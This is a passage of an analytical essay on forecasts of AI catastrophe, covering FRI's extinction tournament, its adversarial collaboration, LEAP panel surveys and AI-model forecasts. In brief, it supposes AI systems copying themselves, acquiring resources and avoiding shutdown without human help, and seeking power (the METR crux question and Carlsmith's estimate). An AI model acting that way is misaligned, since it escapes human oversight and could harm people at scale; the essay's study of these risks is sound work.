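Many participants blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this complaint in "The Extinction Tournament", which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

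By McCluskey's account, the discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, then dragged on across 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey's one clear success was with a forecaster who didn't see how an AI could understand causes. After McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the forecaster began to think the problem was solvable.

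Other participants described similar frustrations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Comments from teammates, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. Another thought written comment threads were inadequate for such complicated subjects and wanted to set up calls. A third said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been taking part for months and nobody had to post any more, but thought bias on both sides mattered more than tiredness. A biology expert failed to convince superforecasters about new ways of killing people with synthetic biology, partly because the rules on hazardous information limited what anyone could say.

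Some participants complained about the quality of their fellow forecasters. One recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, and another remembered someone who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. McCluskey found the superforecasters poorly informed about AI, while another participant thought that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their views.

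These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experience, but they agree on enough to show that much of the discussion was poor. We can't conclude from them that better discussion would have produced agreement, and there was reason to doubt it, since even the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts. FRI set up a second project to find out.

### The second attempt

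In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. FRI recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts. FRI found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, talked in writing and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

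The participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues define this as extinction, or a collapse in which either fewer than a million people are alive or world output is below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

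Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always ask for more hours, but sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led to agreement. That is a fair answer to Alexander, but FRI chose these people because they disagreed so strongly, and people at the extremes may be harder to move than the typical XPT participant.

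FRI also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

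The effect is small partly because the sceptics did not expect such a finding. Karger says they gave it about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought the finding so unlikely, even a tenfold rise adds little to the expected change in their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single question can hardly ever be expected to resolve a big disagreement, because people who agreed that it would settle the matter would already disagree less.

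The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants found it most informative to ask whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI seeking power. Knowing AI's economic effects over the next few years, or its progress in many abilities, would do little to resolve the disagreement. In the XPT too, superforecasters and experts had often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

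The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They also gave similar chances, 90% and 88% respectively, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous.

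Besides covering a longer period, the thousand-year question counted the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing, neither of which would have qualified as an existential catastrophe in the earlier question. Some of the sceptics' rise from 0.12% to 30% must therefore come from the wider range of outcomes, but FRI's figures do not separate this effect from that of the longer period. One reader of the project's summary thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and so found the emphasis on extinction misleading.

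Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from the history of species, in which humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents where they arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

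An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is an example of such an argument. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build powerful, strategically aware AI by 2070, an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones would then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 14%. A concerned participant sees this as breaking a hard question into manageable parts. A sceptic may answer that people who can't picture a step clearly tend to give it a probability near 50%, and that four such steps give about 6% whatever the subject.

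In the XPT, participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. This offers some support for the idea that participants disagreed about how fragile civilisation is, not just about AI. But the same correlation would appear if some people never give estimates below 1%.

Participants also looked to people they trusted. For each group in the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than to want to conform.

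## What later events and newer forecasts show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The tournament had 59 questions, so the count of 172 presumably treats each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely their scores were spread.

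### Forecasts that came due by 2025

Superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

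However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

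The XPT's headline estimates are also medians, so this is mildly encouraging. But a median improves accuracy by cancelling errors in opposite directions, and most participants erred in the same direction on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
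| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Experts did better on all four, though they also gave each result a probability below 50%. The ratios show how strongly the results favour the experts' view of AI progress. If the two groups were considered equally likely to be right about it beforehand, the Olympiad result alone would raise the probability that the experts are right to about 79%. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which would raise that probability to 98%. But multiplying them is valid only if the results are independent, and the same general improvement in language models was behind all four, so the right answer is somewhere between 79% and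 98%.

Experts also expected faster change in climate technology, which made their forecasts in that area less accurate than those of superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These errors may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

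### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

FRI had hoped that the short-run results would help decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. It divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate on the short-run questions, and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

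This weakens the argument that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because of their record. It also fits poorly with the low estimates from participants with high intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who were good at predicting other people's answers. If that skill reliably indicated skill at predicting events, one would expect both skills to go with low estimates.

The evidence is thin, though, because many of the questions were about unlikely events, so a few surprises can decide which forecasters look accurate. Under the Brier score, someone who gave 5% to an event that didn't happen scores only 0.0024 worse than someone who gave it 1%. On the Olympiad question, the gap between the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% made a difference of about 0.12, fifty times as much.

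FRI's summary also correlates views about 2100 with a general accuracy score but gives no separate correlation for the AI questions. A participant who foresaw the progress in mathematics but was far too optimistic about hydrogen could rank in the middle. A test on AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would use very few questions.

The 38 questions also could not test whether faster AI progress makes AI deadlier. A superforecaster can admit being wrong about the Olympiad and still see no way for an AI to kill 800 million people. The arguments about motives, factories and remote populations are as unsettled as they were in 2022.

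### Forecasts of AI progress since the tournament

Superforecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the XPT. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

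The exercise included Todd's own forecasts, some of which came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a monthly FRI survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

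Todd gives two reasons for the errors. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so cautious forecasters predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, forecasters read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same two points to 10% and expects 12% will be far too low.

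Scoring forecasts this early is biased toward finding them too low. Events in July can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. The record for 2025, which is complete, is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median answers to one forecasting survey were mostly good. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and the result was 72.6%. On the test Cybench, they were 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

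Superforecasters have since revised their views of AI's pace more than experts have. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

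On two other questions in that survey, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this in 2030. The other question was about AGI, which FRI defined here as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both groups thought it 80% likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

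Even these forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Both groups expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This panel does not show the XPT's split over timing, in which superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did, or not at all.

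### New estimates of catastrophe

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the LEAP panel about catastrophic risk. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe almost as the XPT did, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For an AI catastrophe, AI must be the direct cause. In September FRI put similar questions to AI models and published the answers on its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) dashboard. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives those answers and the LEAP experts' figures. The table compares both with the XPT's figures.

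| Forecasters | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9.05% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

(For the XPT experts, the AI columns come from AI specialists and the last column from experts of all kinds.)

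The LEAP experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's AI experts, and their total is close to the superforecasters' total in 2022. The two panels are too different for this gap to show that AI experts have become less worried. About 30 AI specialists answered the XPT's questions, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's panel is larger and broader. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in an earlier round of the survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. That round also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

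The XPT and LEAP experts gave similar figures for 2030, but over different periods. The XPT's experts were forecasting more than eight years ahead and LEAP's only four and a half, so LEAP's 0.3% is a higher risk per year.

FRI's highlights of the 2026 survey include no superforecaster estimate for an AI catastrophe, so we can't tell from them whether the XPT's gap has narrowed now that the two groups agree about timelines. They do include estimates for a much milder outcome, an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently take some risks from AI seriously. In the XPT, the two groups disagreed more as the outcome got worse, and the same may be true in the 2026 survey.

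FRI also asked experts to assume that AI would progress slowly or rapidly until 2030. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid case. The difference was proportionally larger for a catastrophe by 2030, at 0.08% and 1%. Forecasters with a wide range of views argued that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, while some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity died.

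These answers come closer than any XPT result to showing how the speed of AI progress relates to its danger, though they record what experts believe, not what AI does. They also make the difference between the panels more striking, because LEAP's experts gave 10% for 2100 even when assuming rapid progress, while the XPT's AI specialists gave 12% without that assumption.

Forecasts are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. Its definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above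 85%.

LEAP's forecasts imply roughly 15% to 18% by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold but a far lower death toll. Some of this difference arises because the 18 risks overlap and include gradual harms, such as unemployment and inequality, which can cost $100 billion without any single event. Asking about risks one at a time may also raise the estimates, since each question prompts respondents to imagine a particular disaster.

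### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

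The case for taking these numbers seriously comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) test of forecasting skill. According to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the developer Cassi and some other systems had probably caught up with the best humans in July 2026. Cassi's specialised system combines several models and breaks each question into smaller ones. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models like AIRO's are about six months behind such systems.

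Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it has an obvious interest in doing so because it sells superforecasters' predictions and competes with AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones are still pending. *Not So Fast* adds that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone. The first objection is the important one for AIRO. Like the superforecasters' record, a model's success at predicting next month's prices is no evidence of how well it can forecast 2100.

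There are more specific reasons for doubt. Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. AIRO includes such questions. On the assumption that AI capabilities would reach the top quarter of a model's own forecasts within six months, the model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Good forecasters, both human and machine, have also done worst on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

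The models may also be repeating what people have published. AIRO's figures for 2100, 12.3% and 19%, are almost the same as the 12% and 20% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022. This could be a coincidence, but a model that searches the web for estimates of catastrophic risk will probably find the XPT.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found signs of such copying even when models had no web access. Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, which averaging human opinion would not explain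 alone, but Kauk still thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. AIRO's agreement with the XPT's experts is therefore weak evidence that the experts were right.

### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Several, including those on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services, will show whether progress on AI benchmarks has turned into economic change. Others concern global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two. FRI will then be able to see whether people whose forecasts were accurate over five to eight years hold different views about 2100 from those whose forecasts were not.

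The questions about catastrophe itself will hardly help show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no AI catastrophe would happen by 2030, and AI experts gave 99.65%. If none happens, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

A more useful question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by a factor of nine, more than any of the four AI results known by 2025. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of less than 1.1, because the experts also thought it unlikely. The result depends on one person's judgement of a disputed term, and a yes would not show whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.
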